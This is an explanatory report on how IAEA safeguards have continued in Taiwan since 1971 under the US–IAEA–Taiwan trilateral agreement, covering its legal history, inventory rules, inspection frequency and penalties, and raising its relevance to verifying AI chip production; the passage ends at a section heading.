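# IAEA Safeguards in Taiwan: The US–IAEA–Taiwan Trilateral Arrangement and What It Implies for Verifying Chip Production

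## What are IAEA safeguards, and why is Taiwan an unusual case?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental body in Vienna that promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear facilities to check that their owners use them peacefully. Its checks, called safeguards, use accounting, inspection and surveillance to look for nuclear material or equipment going into weapons. Nearly every state has a safeguards agreement with the agency. The IAEA also inspects facilities in Taiwan, but Taiwan is unusual because it lost its seat at the agency in 1971, most governments do not recognise it as a state, and the United States is a third party to the main agreement under which the inspectors work there.

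### The agency and its Board

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the United Nations in his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953. The IAEA was established when its founding treaty, the Statute, entered into force on 29 July 1957. All member states meet once a year in a General Conference. A smaller body, the Board of Governors, approves safeguards agreements and rules on non-compliance. The outgoing Board designates some of the next Board's members, and the General Conference elects the others. According to Mayhew's *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026), a history of the Board drawn from the agency's archives, the Board's composition was among the most controversial questions in the drafting of the Statute and has remained so. A territory outside the agency cannot hold a seat on the Board, so it has no vote on its own inspections.

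The IAEA cannot force its way into a building. It can report a refusal to the UN Security Council, which can issue binding demands and, as a last resort, authorise military force, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). A refusal can still last a long time. As the IAEA's Board prepared to meet in June 2026, Iran's suspension of cooperation had kept inspectors from fully monitoring its nuclear programme since 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA’s inability to enter Iran blocks oversight of nuclear program* (2026).

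Safeguards therefore rest on consent, and the Statute allows several ways of giving it. The agency applies safeguards to projects it has assisted. A state can also request them for any of its own nuclear activities. Finally, the agency may apply them "at the request of the parties, to any bilateral or multilateral arrangement", as quoted in the IAEA's safeguards glossary. This last provision matters for Taiwan because it lets a supplier and a customer have the agency police their deal.

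### What an inspector checks

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. The main task is to check records of nuclear material against the material itself. The operator of a reactor or fuel plant keeps records of the uranium and plutonium on the site, and the national authority sends reports to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the records with the reports, then count fuel assemblies (the bundles of rods that go into a reactor), measure some of the material and take samples for laboratory analysis. They seal containers so that they can tell at the next visit whether anyone has opened them, and they install cameras and review the recordings. They also compare the plant with the design information that the state has submitted, because someone could use an undeclared doorway or pipe to move material past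 the cameras.

A cheating operator could easily get around safeguards that relied on records alone. The IAEA expects that such an operator might overstate how much material has left the site, replace real assemblies with dummies, borrow material from another plant during an inspection, or obstruct the inspectors. Measurements can detect dummy assemblies, and seals or cameras at the other plant can reveal that material was borrowed.

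Counting works well for solid objects but less well once a plant dissolves them. Every measurement of a liquid or powder carries some error, so the records and the stock never match exactly. If a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 8 kg, which is also the smallest loss the agency most wants to be sure of detecting. The Office of Technology Assessment judged in 1995 that the accounting methods then in use could not give high confidence of detecting the loss of one bomb's worth a year from a large plant. It added that cameras, seals and design checks help by an amount that is very hard to quantify. It also made the more general point, which still holds, that inspectors can never definitively prove compliance, though they may be able to prove a violation.

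### From listed items to whole countries

How much an inspector may look at depends on the agreement. The older kind provides item-specific safeguards and usually follows INFCIRC/66, a model that the Board approved in 1965. Each agreement lists particular material, equipment and facilities, which the state promises not to use for any military purpose. Inspectors can detect the diversion of listed material or the misuse of a listed plant. In one example of misuse from the IAEA glossary, an operator puts undeclared uranium into a safeguarded reactor, leaves it there until some of it has become plutonium, and takes it out again.

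Inspectors have no authority over anything that isn't on the list. A state could run an unlisted reactor without breaking the agreement, as long as it kept the listed items out of it. India, Israel and Pakistan are the states that still have safeguards of this kind, according to a summary of the agency's findings for 2024 in Energy Jobline (2025).

Some item-specific agreements began as arrangements between two countries. Before the IAEA was ready to inspect, a supplier country would sell a reactor or fuel and reserve the right to check on it. Later the two countries asked the agency to take over, and all three signed what the IAEA calls a safeguards transfer agreement. The agreement for Taiwan of 6 December 1971 is one of these.

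Full-scope safeguards came with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in March 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise in it not to make or acquire any, and to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. The Board approved the model text for these agreements, INFCIRC/153, on 20 April 1971. Under such an agreement the unlisted reactor down the road is a violation. (There is a gap for military uses that are not explosive, such as submarine propulsion, for which a state may withdraw material from safeguards under an arrangement with the agency.)

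For about twenty years this was less true in practice, because inspectors concentrated on the places that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had run a large covert weapons programme, some of it close to the research sites that inspectors were visiting. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that checking declared material had dealt with only part of the problem, and probably not the most important part.

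The Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in May 1997, was the main legal response. A state that accepts it tells the agency about its uranium mines, nuclear research, and manufacture and trade of specialised equipment, as well as its stocks of nuclear material. Inspectors get wider access, sometimes at a few hours' notice, and can take environmental samples, which may reveal traces of undeclared work. If a state has both a full-scope agreement and the protocol, and the IAEA finds no sign of a problem, the agency may conclude that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities. It does not draw that conclusion about the whole country from an item-specific agreement.

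Even so, a well-hidden workshop that handles no nuclear material is hard for the IAEA to find. The agency is not an intelligence service, and it often needs a member state to tell it where to look. None of these agreements can stop a state from learning the technology, openly building up a civilian stockpile and then expelling the inspectors.

### Plutonium and the 8-kilogram figure

A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Plutonium was the worry in Taiwan, and producing it takes few steps. While a reactor runs, some of the uranium in its fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. The used fuel contains this plutonium mixed with leftover uranium and intensely radioactive waste. To make a bomb, somebody has to separate the plutonium chemically, which is called "reprocessing", and then turn it into metal. American scientists developed reprocessing for the wartime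 bomb programme, and some of the plutonium went into the weapon dropped on Nagasaki, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). The difficulty is that reprocessing later gained civilian uses, so a reprocessing plant can have a peaceful explanation.

The IAEA estimates how long each starting material would take to become finished metal parts for a weapon:

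| Starting material | Time to finished metal parts |
|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds, such as oxide | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium still inside used fuel | 1–3 months |

These figures assume a state that has already built and tested everything it needs, including the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. A country with used fuel but nowhere to reprocess it would need much longer than the time in the bottom row. A small reprocessing laboratory can therefore cause more alarm than a large power station, because it removes the slowest step and leaves inspectors weeks instead of months to notice a theft.

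The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", which is 8 kg for plutonium. It defines this as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded", allowing for material lost in manufacturing. *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* (Moore, 2025) calls it a mistake to treat this amount as the minimum needed for a bomb, as people often do. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg, based on different assumptions about the adversary.

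Moore also explains why the number is hard to change. The agency wants to inspect often enough that nobody can divert a significant quantity between visits. Halving the figure would mean inspecting about twice as often, which member states would have to pay for. The 8 kg is therefore best read as a planning figure that reflects budget limits as well as some physics.

### Taiwan's position

Taiwan's government calls itself the Republic of China, and until 1971 it held China's seat at the United Nations. It joined the IAEA in September 1957, and 11 UN members recognise it today, according to Wikipedia's *Member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Governments disagreed about who should represent China before the agency existed. Mayhew found that in 1956 the Soviet and Czechoslovak delegations wanted the invitation to the conference on the agency's Statute to go to the People's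 Republic in Beijing.

The Republic of China (Taiwan) ratified the NPT in 1970. In October 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the People's Republic, and Taiwan also lost its place at the IAEA. Taiwan never concluded the full-scope safeguards agreement with the IAEA that the treaty requires. It had little time to do so, since the model text was only six months old at the time of the vote.

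Governments disagree about whether the NPT still binds Taiwan. When Beijing ratified the treaty, it called Taiwan's earlier ratification "illegal". The authorities in Taipei say they will continue to abide by the treaty, and the United States regards them as bound by it, as the White House told Congress in January 2014 when it submitted a new nuclear cooperation agreement with Taiwan. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) gives the number of states with safeguards agreements in force as 191, with a footnote that reads in full "And Taiwan, China." The next footnote disclaims any opinion on the legal status of any territory.

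Taiwan had two narrower agreements instead of a full-scope one. The first, of October 1969 (INFCIRC/133), covered the Taiwan Research Reactor (TRR), a 40-megawatt reactor that Taiwan bought from Canada, together with its fuel and its heavy water, which slows neutrons to keep the reaction going. The second, the trilateral agreement of December 1971 between the IAEA, the Republic of China and the United States (INFCIRC/158), covered what the United States had supplied.

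The TRR belonged to the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER), which the government founded in 1968 and which became the centre of the suspect work that Washington forced Taiwan to stop in the 1970s and again in 1988. According to the White House, INER once converted uranium, fabricated fuel, operated three research reactors, reprocessed fuel on a small scale and handled plutonium, but has since given up all these activities. Together they covered most of the plutonium route to a weapon, but each also has a civilian use, so the list does not settle what INER's managers intended.

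On 1 January 1979 the United States moved its recognition from Taipei to Beijing, so it no longer recognized a government in Taiwan with which it could formally sign agreements. Congress solved this with the Taiwan Relations Act, which extends to Taiwan the American laws that refer to foreign "nations", including the one on nuclear cooperation. The act also routes official dealings through the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT), whose counterpart is Taiwan's Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO). Neither is officially an embassy. AIT and TECRO sign the agreements, and government departments on each side carry them out. For the nuclear agreement of 20 December 2013, the American side named its Departments of State, Energy, Defense and Commerce and its Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Taiwan's side named its Atomic Energy Council. The agreement refers to "the authorities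 represented by TECRO" where a treaty would refer to a government.

Taiwan also manufactures chips for artificial intelligence, and an international agreement to limit them would have to cover factories in a territory that most states do not recognise as a state. Could an arrangement like the nuclear one give inspectors access to those factories?

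## How did inspections continue after Taiwan lost its IAEA seat?

Inspections continued because the IAEA's staff, the Secretariat, concluded that they still had to apply the safeguards agreements Taipei had already signed. In December 1971 the Board decided that Beijing represented China, but it did not cancel those agreements, and the Secretariat treated representation as a separate matter from whether they were in force. Beijing rejected the inspections, but it took no part in the agency until 1984, so it was absent when the Board could have ended them.

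### The agreements that Taipei had signed

The United States and the Republic of China signed a nuclear cooperation agreement on 18 July 1955, two years before the IAEA was founded. Taiwan could receive American equipment and material if it used them only for peaceful purposes, and the United States had the right to check. According to the preamble of the 1971 agreement, published in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972), both governments wanted the agency to take over the checking as soon as it could. The two governments and the agency signed their first trilateral agreement in 1964.

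The agreement on the TRR entered into force on 13 October 1969 (IAEA, *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement*, 1969). The agency classed it as a "unilateral submission", meaning that the Republic of China put the reactor under safeguards on its own, with neither Canada nor the United States as a party.

| Agreement | Parties | Date | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation agreement | Republic of China, United States | Signed 18 July 1955 | American nuclear supplies |
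| INFCIRC/72 | The same two and the IAEA | Signed 21 September 1964 | American supplies, with the IAEA as inspector |
| INFCIRC/133 | Republic of China, IAEA | In force 13 October 1969 | The TRR |
| INFCIRC/158 | Republic of China, United States, IAEA | Signed and in force 6 December 1971 | American supplies, replacing INFCIRC/72 |

Taiwan's regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), confuses the two trilateral agreements. Its web page *IAEA*, last updated on 30 December 2025, dates the signing of INFCIRC/158 to 1964. The agreement is dated 6 December 1971, and one of its clauses replaces the earlier agreement of 21 September 1964. Readers given the 1964 date would have no reason to ask how the signing related to the UN vote of 1971.

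### The autumn of 1971

Taipei had kept China's seat at the IAEA partly because the agency followed the UN. In 1950 the General Assembly had recommended that other UN bodies take its position into account when there was a dispute over who represented a member. The IAEA's General Conference cited this recommendation in 1970, when it accepted the credentials of Taipei's delegate and declined to act on any proposal to change China's representation. Taipei lost the seat a year later, when the IAEA again followed the UN.

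On 27 September 1971, the IAEA General Conference elected "China" to the Board as the member for the Far East, for a term ending in 1973, according to the IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (1971). Taipei still represented China, so the seat went to Taipei. On 25 October, the UN General Assembly adopted *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758 (XXVI)* (1971) by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions. The resolution recognised Beijing's representatives as China's only legitimate ones and expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", Taiwan's president, from the UN and "all the organizations related to it".

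Bodies inside the UN, such as UNICEF, applied the resolution automatically, according to *Representation of China Within the United Nations System* (1972), a set of documents published by the American Society of International Law. The IAEA and the UN's specialised agencies made decisions through their own governing bodies, so the resolution did not settle the matter at the IAEA. On 26 October the UN Secretary-General cabled the resolution to the heads of these organisations and reminded them of the 1950 recommendation.

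The Board adopted a resolution on the representation of China on 9 December. The IAEA's *Annual Report 1 July 1971-30 June 1972* (1972) describes it as "similar" to the General Assembly's, so the Board presumably also recognised Beijing and removed Taipei's representatives.

Three days earlier, IAEA Director General Sigvard Eklund had signed the new trilateral agreement in Vienna with Tsiang-chang Liu for the Republic of China and Dwight J. Porter for the United States. It took effect on signature.

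The Board had approved the request for the agreement on 23 February, eight months before the UN voted, and Taipei still held China's seat at the agency when the agreement was signed on 6 December, though the parties may well have hurried to sign it. The IAEA's accounts also used 9 December as the cutoff, crediting earlier payments to "the authority representing China in the Agency at that time". A later signature might not have changed much, because the agency was still applying safeguards under the 1964 agreement and the staff could have made the same argument about that one.

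After the decision, the IAEA continued safeguards in Taiwan but ended all its technical cooperation and research support there during 1972. Its list of safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 1972 still included INFCIRC/133 and INFCIRC/158, with the "Republic of China" as a party to both and a note disclaiming any opinion on the legal status of any territory or its authorities. In a separate list, the IAEA put Taiwan's three reactors under "China": a 1-megawatt reactor at Hsinchu, a "zero power" reactor at Lungtan and the TRR.

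### Why the Secretariat thought it had to inspect

In 1972, Romania's embassy in Vienna sent home a series of secret telegrams about the argument inside the agency. The telegrams give one delegation's view, and Romania was not neutral. It had proposed the December resolution, it sat on the Board, and its diplomats wanted Beijing to hear about the inspections from them. The diplomats also relied on what officials told them and sometimes got details wrong, as in one telegram that gives the size of the Canadian reactor as "600 MWh".

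On 15 March the Romanian Embassy in Vienna (1972) reported that the Secretariat had published the trilateral agreement under American pressure. The embassy also alleged that the Secretariat had held back the text until after the Board meeting of 29 February so that the Board would not discuss inspections in Taiwan.

The dates fit the charge of delay. The IAEA circulated INFCIRC/158 to its members on 8 March 1972, 93 days after the signature and eight days after that Board meeting. It had circulated the TRR agreement only 17 days after that agreement entered into force. This single comparison cannot establish a motive, and the claim of American pressure remains the embassy's own conclusion.

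According to the same telegram, the IAEA's Legal Department believed that the agreements signed before the December resolution were valid unless the Board decided otherwise, and that the resolution did not rule out inspections. If no member state opposed the published text, the Secretariat intended to conclude that nobody objected to the agreements.

The Romanians described Eklund as generally in favour of breaking off ties with Taipei's representatives. They thought he might be waiting for an objection that would force the Board to debate the matter and give him instructions.

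*Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu* (Aninoiu, 1972) reports that by April the staff were planning an inspection for May or June. The United States and Canada insisted on it, as did John Hall, Eklund's American deputy, and Shinyichi Sughihara, the Japanese head of the Legal Department. The agency's Inspector General, R. Rometsch, was also in favour. Aninoiu attributed Hall's view to his nationality. Sughihara, who was in charge of the legal theory, had made it clear that his government thought Japan's security would suffer if the inspections stopped, which gave Japan a strong interest in the theory being right.

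Like the Romanians, American diplomats in Vienna recorded Rometsch's worries about Taiwan. In *Nuclear Safeguards in ROC*, a State Department telegram from the early 1970s, they reported his concern that Taipei was trying to buy a pilot plant from France that would let it develop its own reprocessing.

Eklund wanted to go to Beijing himself to discuss the inspection and China's participation in the agency. Meanwhile, the Secretariat was willing to inspect quietly and keep the Chinese government fully informed.

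### The inspection of October 1972

The spring dates passed without a visit. According to Popescu (1972), *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Ion Voicu*, Eklund said in September that the Secretariat would feel obliged to inspect that autumn unless the Board's autumn meeting or the General Conference cancelled the agreements and forbade inspections. Popescu heard this from S. Nakicenovic, a director in the safeguards department.

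*Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Deputy Minister Nicolae Ecobescu* (Aninoiu, 1972) reported that the IAEA Secretariat had scheduled the visit to Taiwan for 23–25 October, chiefly at Canada's request. The Secretariat chose Lewis Solem, the American head of its Far East section, to make the visit. He would also check equipment that the United States had delivered, so his trip would cover the subject matter of both agreements.

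The TRR was still under construction. The Romanian Embassy in Vienna (1972) reported on 29 November that Solem's task there was to check its progress and meet the people who would run it. Nakicenovic said that "nothing worrying" had come up. He added that within two or three years the reactor could allow Taiwan to produce 10–15 kg of plutonium a year, more than the 8 kg the IAEA treats as a significant quantity. The staff expected to make a second inspection around mid-1973.

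The embassy called this the agency's "first inspection in Taiwan", but the agency had applied safeguards there under an agreement since the 1960s. The Romanians may have meant the first visit to the TRR, or the first since the Board's decision.

### What Beijing said, and what it did

Canada took on explaining the inspection to Beijing. Its deputy representative at the IAEA, T. Hammond, told the Romanians beforehand that Canada would argue that the inspections served the security of the whole region, including China's, and that Canada was partly responsible for keeping its reactor in peaceful use. He hoped Beijing would understand.

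China did not explicitly agree. On 30 November, Aninoiu relayed an account from Sung En-Fan, first counsellor at the Chinese embassy in Vienna. According to Sung, the Canadian embassy in Beijing had asked the Chinese government for tacit approval, and the Foreign Ministry had replied that China did not accept any future contact between the IAEA and Taiwan and rejected further inspections there. Although this is a Chinese diplomat's account to a friendly embassy, it leaves little doubt about China's official position.

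Beijing did little at the agency to enforce that position. Taipei had won a Board seat in September 1971 in the name of "China", with a term that ran until 1973. The IAEA's 1972 annual report still counted China as a Board member and recorded its entire contribution for that year, $539,580, as unpaid. If Beijing had taken up the seat, it could have asked the Board to forbid the inspections. But the Romanians concluded from a Chinese speech at the UN about the agency's work that Beijing was content to stay out for a while.

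This left Romania as the most likely challenger. Its embassy considered the October inspection "without a doubt, a violation" of the December resolution, but advised against raising it at the Board's next meeting because Beijing seemed to have so little interest. Instead, it proposed that Romania's governor on the Board privately warn Eklund that Romania would raise the issue if the inspections continued. The embassy also agreed with the Secretariat that stopping the inspections would not bring Beijing into the agency, so Romania had little to gain from challenging them.

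### How good was the legal argument?

The wording of Resolution 2758 supports the Secretariat's position. The General Assembly decided who could speak for China and who had to leave, and the resolution does not mention treaties or inspections. If the Board's resolution was similar, the Legal Department had good reason to think that it did not affect the agreements.

The American signature also helped inspections continue. The agency had promised both the United States and Taipei that it would apply safeguards to the listed items. The United States was still a member and wanted the promise kept, and Taipei's loss of its seat did not obviously release the agency from it.

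The Board's silence suggests acceptance because it continued after members had the text. Silence at the February meeting alone would be weak evidence if the Secretariat really did withhold the text from that meeting, since a Board can hardly accept an agreement it has not seen. The annual report of July 1972, formally the Board's own report to the General Conference, listed both agreements as still in force. The Conference met that autumn and left them in place.

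The Secretariat also argued, less convincingly, that Taiwan's adherence to the NPT obliged the agency to inspect even without a full-scope agreement. Taiwan's adherence was a good political reason to continue inspections, but inspectors get their rights from such an agreement, not from the treaty alone.

Beijing could have objected on much broader grounds. In a note that the United Nations received on 29 September 1972, less than four weeks before the inspection, its foreign minister declared that the "Chiang Kai-shek clique" had had no right to represent China since 1 October 1949, and that any multilateral treaty it had signed in China's name since then was illegal and void. If the same reasoning applied to safeguards agreements, those of 1964 and 1969 would also be void, and the three days between the signature and the Board's decision would be irrelevant. Resolution 2758 gives this view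 some support because it says that Taipei's representatives "unlawfully" occupied their place.

The IAEA could not easily accept this. It had recognised Taipei's credentials as recently as 1970, and accepting this would have meant saying that it had spent years making agreements with people who had no authority to sign them.

The Secretariat seems never to have resolved whether the agreements bound China as a state or only the authorities in Taiwan. If they bound China, then after 9 December 1971 Beijing was the Chinese party to them, and any party could end the 1971 agreement on six months' notice. If they bound only the authorities in Taiwan, the agency was working with a government whose representatives its own Board had just removed. Beijing would have had trouble using the notice provision, though, because giving notice would have meant admitting that the agreement was valid.

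The TRR worried inspectors most, but its inspections had the weakest legal basis. The Republic of China was the IAEA's only partner in the 1969 agreement, so after it lost its seat, no member state could insist that the agency meet its obligations. Canada pressed for the inspection as the reactor's supplier, but it was not a party to the agreement.

On balance, the theory was good enough for a Secretariat that had received no instructions. It held only as long as the Board did not decide otherwise, so it would not have survived a hostile majority. The inspections depended on the People's Republic of China, the government with the strongest objection, leaving its seat empty.

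### Since Beijing joined

The People's Republic joined the IAEA in 1984 and could then raise the issue of inspections in Taiwan itself. By then Washington had also recognised Beijing, so Taipei was the only party to the 1971 agreement that still regarded the Republic of China as the government of China. The inspections have still continued through four decades of Chinese membership. In practice Beijing tolerates what it rejected in 1972, which is some evidence that it, too, prefers that Taiwan be inspected.

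China has not softened its position on Taiwan's representation. Its consulate in Ho Chi Minh City posted the text of Resolution 2758 online as recently as June 2025.

In 1972 the IAEA still wrote "Republic of China" when it listed the parties to the agreements. It now writes "Taiwan, China", which leaves out the government and describes the territory as part of China. This gives Beijing the wording it wants on the point it cares about most, without affecting the inspectors' rights, which come from agreements that still use the old name.

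Day-to-day contact with the IAEA goes through the Taipei Economic and Cultural Office in Austria, whose name does not mention a government either. Since 1995 the NSC has posted a nuclear expert there to liaise with the IAEA and help coordinate the inspections.

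## What does the trilateral agreement oblige each party to do?

Under the trilateral agreement, Taiwan promises not to put any item on a list to military use, the IAEA promises to check that it doesn't, and the United States suspends its own right to inspect the listed items. The United States also makes a promise similar to Taiwan's about a second, narrower list of items on American soil. The agreement calls each list an "Inventory", and most of the duties in its 33 sections apply to an item only while it is on one.

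The text the IAEA circulated in 1972 is only ten pages long because it takes most of its rules and procedures from earlier IAEA documents. The procedures for records, reports and inspections come from *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965, as Provisionally Extended in 1966 and 1968)* (1968), a revision of the INFCIRC/66 model. The rules for inspectors' visits come from *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961).

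### The pledges

Taiwan undertakes in Section 2 not to use any listed material, equipment or facility "in such a way as to further any military purpose". Unlike a full-scope agreement, the undertaking makes no exception for submarine reactors.

The text does not mention nuclear explosives, so a government could have argued that a nuclear explosion to dig a canal was not military. In February 1975 the IAEA's Director General told the Board that the pledge ruled out nuclear explosive devices of any kind, according to the IAEA's *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989), a study comparing types of safeguards agreement. Many later agreements explicitly prohibit such devices. The 1971 agreement keeps the old wording, and the only revision on the IAEA's page for it is an April 1972 correction in French.

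Section 3 contains the American pledge, which covers listed equipment, facilities and "special fissionable material" (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium). The American list starts with special fissionable material that was produced in Taiwan under safeguards and then shipped to the United States. It also includes any American facility while it holds that material, so IAEA inspectors could in principle follow Taiwanese plutonium into an American plant.

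The duties are therefore reciprocal on paper, but they always constrained Taiwan more than the United States. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so an inspector had little to discover there. With the IAEA's agreement, it could also substitute an equivalent amount of the same element for material on the list. Taiwan had no right to inspect American plants, so the agreement had no such right to suspend or revive.

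Under Section 4, the IAEA must apply safeguards to the listed items to ensure "so far as it is able" that nobody uses them for military purposes.

### How coverage spreads

| | Taiwan's inventory | American inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Category I | Equipment, facilities and material from the United States; plutonium and other special fissionable material produced with them; other nuclear material processed or used in them | Special fissionable material produced in Taiwan and sent to the United States, and any produced from it there |
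| Category II | Any facility while it has Category I equipment in it, or while it holds or processes Category I material | Any equipment or facility while it holds or processes Category I material |
| Category III | Material that is exempt from safeguards, or on which the IAEA has suspended them | The same |

The list was meant to grow as Taiwan used what the United States supplied. If the United States supplies a reactor, all the uranium that Taiwan loads into it goes on the list, whoever sold the uranium, and so does the plutonium that forms in the reactor. If someone later separates that plutonium and uses it to make more, the new material is covered too. Without this rule, Taiwan could have bought an American reactor, run it on fuel from elsewhere and kept the plutonium outside safeguards.

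A building can also be on the list temporarily. If Taiwan stores American fuel in its own warehouse, the warehouse is in Category II until the fuel leaves. Other uranium in the warehouse doesn't go on the list just because it is stored near the American fuel.

If only some of the fuel in a reactor from another supplier is American, the IAEA procedures determine how much of the reactor's plutonium is under safeguards. If safeguarded fuel contains at least 30 per cent of the fissionable isotopes in the reactor, safeguards cover all the plutonium produced. Below 30 per cent, they cover the same percentage of the plutonium as the safeguarded fuel's share of the isotopes, so a 20 per cent share would put a fifth of the new plutonium under safeguards. But if the reactor contained a listed piece of American equipment, safeguards would cover all of its plutonium regardless of the fuel share.

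Category III covers material exempt from inspection. A state can request exemption for up to 1 kg of special fissionable material in total and up to 10 tonnes of natural uranium. Material produced in reactors below 3 megawatts can also qualify, and the 1-megawatt reactor at Hsinchu was small enough. Taiwan's pledge still applies to exempt material because it remains on the list. But read literally, the agreement also keeps American inspection rights suspended for this material, because the suspension depends on whether an item is listed, not on whether anyone inspects it. The resulting inspection gap is small for plutonium, since 1 kg is an eighth of the IAEA's significant quantity.

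### One consignment of fuel

When an American company ships enriched uranium fuel to a power station in Taiwan, the two governments must jointly notify the IAEA, normally within two weeks of its arrival. They give the fuel's composition, form and quantity, the dates of shipment and receipt, and the names of the sender and recipient. For natural uranium in lots of up to a tonne, they can report every three months instead. Taiwan could not easily leave out an American delivery, because the United States would be expected to report it too.

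The IAEA then has 30 days either to tell both governments that it has listed the fuel or to say that it cannot apply safeguards to it. The fuel could therefore be in Taiwan unlisted for about 44 days, during which Taiwan's Section 2 pledge would not cover it. The United States would still have the right to inspect it, because Section 6 suspends that right only "while" an item is listed.

The IAEA must accept the power station for listing before the operator moves the listed fuel there. The agency first reviews the station's design to check that inspectors will be able to work there.

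Plutonium forms in the fuel once the reactor is running. Taiwan declares the amount in its routine reports, which the IAEA receives between two and twelve times a year. But the agreement treats the plutonium as listed from the moment it is produced, so safeguards cover it even if a report is late. Nobody can weigh plutonium that is still inside a fuel rod, so Taiwan calculates the amount, and the IAEA may check the calculation. If Taiwan calculated 200 kg and the IAEA 210 kg, the IAEA's figure would apply until the parties agreed on another.

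Eventually the operator will want to move the used fuel. There are three places it could go:

- **Within Taiwan.** If the fuel goes to a facility that the IAEA has not yet accepted, such as a new reprocessing laboratory, Taiwan must give notice and wait for acceptance before moving it.
- **To the United States.** The two governments again notify the IAEA jointly. The supplied uranium comes off Taiwan's list on arrival, and the plutonium moves to the American one.
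- **To another country.** The fuel can leave only if the IAEA has arranged to safeguard it there, or accepts another system of safeguards as broadly equivalent.

INFCIRC/158 does not forbid Taiwan to reprocess the fuel. Under the IAEA's procedures, the staff cannot ask a state to stop building or operating a plant without an explicit decision by the Board. An American veto over reprocessing would have to come from the US–Taiwan cooperation agreement, and Section 6 does not change any of the other rights in that agreement.

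### How often inspectors can come

The IAEA sets the maximum number of routine visits with a unit called the "effective kilogram". A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so the 30 tonnes in the example come to 30,000 × 0.03², or 27 effective kilograms. The agency takes whichever is largest of the material in the reactor, the yearly throughput and the most plutonium or other special fissionable material that the reactor could produce in a year:

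| Effective kilograms | Most routine inspections a year |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 0 |
| More than 1, up to 5 | 1 |
| More than 5, up to 10 | 2 |
| More than 10, up to 15 | 3 |
| Each further 5, up to 60 | 1 more, up to 12 |
| More than 60 | Access at all times |

A power reactor holding 80 tonnes of the same fuel would come to 72 effective kilograms, so inspectors could visit whenever they needed to. A separate 1969 agreement applied the same table to the TRR. The IAEA's Nakicenovic predicted that the TRR could make 10–15 kg of plutonium a year. If he was right and that was the reactor's largest figure, the limit would have been three routine inspections a year.

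The rule for small reprocessing plants looks weak. Inspectors may make only two routine visits to a plant that handles no more than 5 kg of plutonium a year, although a prepared state could turn plutonium oxide into weapon parts within weeks. The agency presumably accepted so few visits because such a plant would need more than a year to separate a significant quantity, but someone could bring in plutonium separated elsewhere. The agency can also make a special inspection if a report suggests the need or something unforeseen requires immediate action.

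The IAEA proposes each inspector by name, nationality and grade, and Taiwan has 30 days to accept or object. Taiwan can also object later to an inspector it has accepted. If it repeatedly refuses inspectors, the Director General can take the matter to the Board. A routine visit normally requires a week's notice, including the names of the inspectors and the places and materials they will inspect. A special inspection can take place at 24 hours' notice, and no notice is required where inspectors have access at all times. Taiwan may send escorts and choose the inspectors' routes, but the escorts must not delay the inspectors.

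The United States receives copies of both inventories every year, or at other times if it gives two weeks' notice. But the IAEA may not tell any state, including the United States, what it learns from inspections, except for what the Board is entitled to see and a few items that the Board may decide to publish.

### If the IAEA cannot do its work

Under Section 23, the Board decides whether a government has broken the agreement. If it finds a breach, it calls on that government to fix it immediately. If the government does not fix it within a reasonable time, the Board may release the IAEA from its duty to apply safeguards for as long as the IAEA cannot apply them effectively.

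Sections 6 and 7 keep this penalty from simply freeing a violator from inspection. When the IAEA is released from its duty, the items concerned come off the inventory automatically. The American right to inspect them was suspended only while they were listed, so it revives without new negotiation. If Washington asks, the IAEA may share what it knows about the items to help the United States use its rights effectively. The text says "may", so the agency could refuse.

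The same thing happens without a breach if the Board determines "for any other reason" that the IAEA can no longer ensure that a listed item is not in military use. This wording looks broad enough to cover a political decision. If the Board had given in to Beijing in 1972 and the agency could no longer inspect in Taiwan, American inspectors would probably have inspected the American-supplied facilities instead, an outcome Beijing was unlikely to prefer. The TRR agreement that the IAEA published in 1969 has no such provision, because no other government was a party to it.

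The Board can also use the penalties in Article XII.C of the Statute. It can order the agency or a member state to cut off assistance, call for the return of material and equipment, and report the breach to the UN Security Council. The agency can suspend a member's rights. Taiwan had already lost its membership and the agency's assistance by the end of 1972, so the penalties that could still affect Taiwan were the loss of American fuel and the return of American equipment, both of which depended on the United States.

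Disputes that the parties cannot settle by negotiation go to arbitration if any one of them asks. When a dispute involves all three, each names an arbitrator, and those three choose two more. The tribunal decides by majority, and its decisions bind all the parties. A smaller tribunal can hear a dispute between two parties, but only if all three agree that it does not concern the third, so the United States can insist on taking part in a dispute between Taiwan and the IAEA. If an arbitrator has not been appointed within 30 days, a party can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. If the Board requires it, the parties must carry out its decisions immediately, so Taiwan cannot use arbitration to delay them.

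### What falls outside

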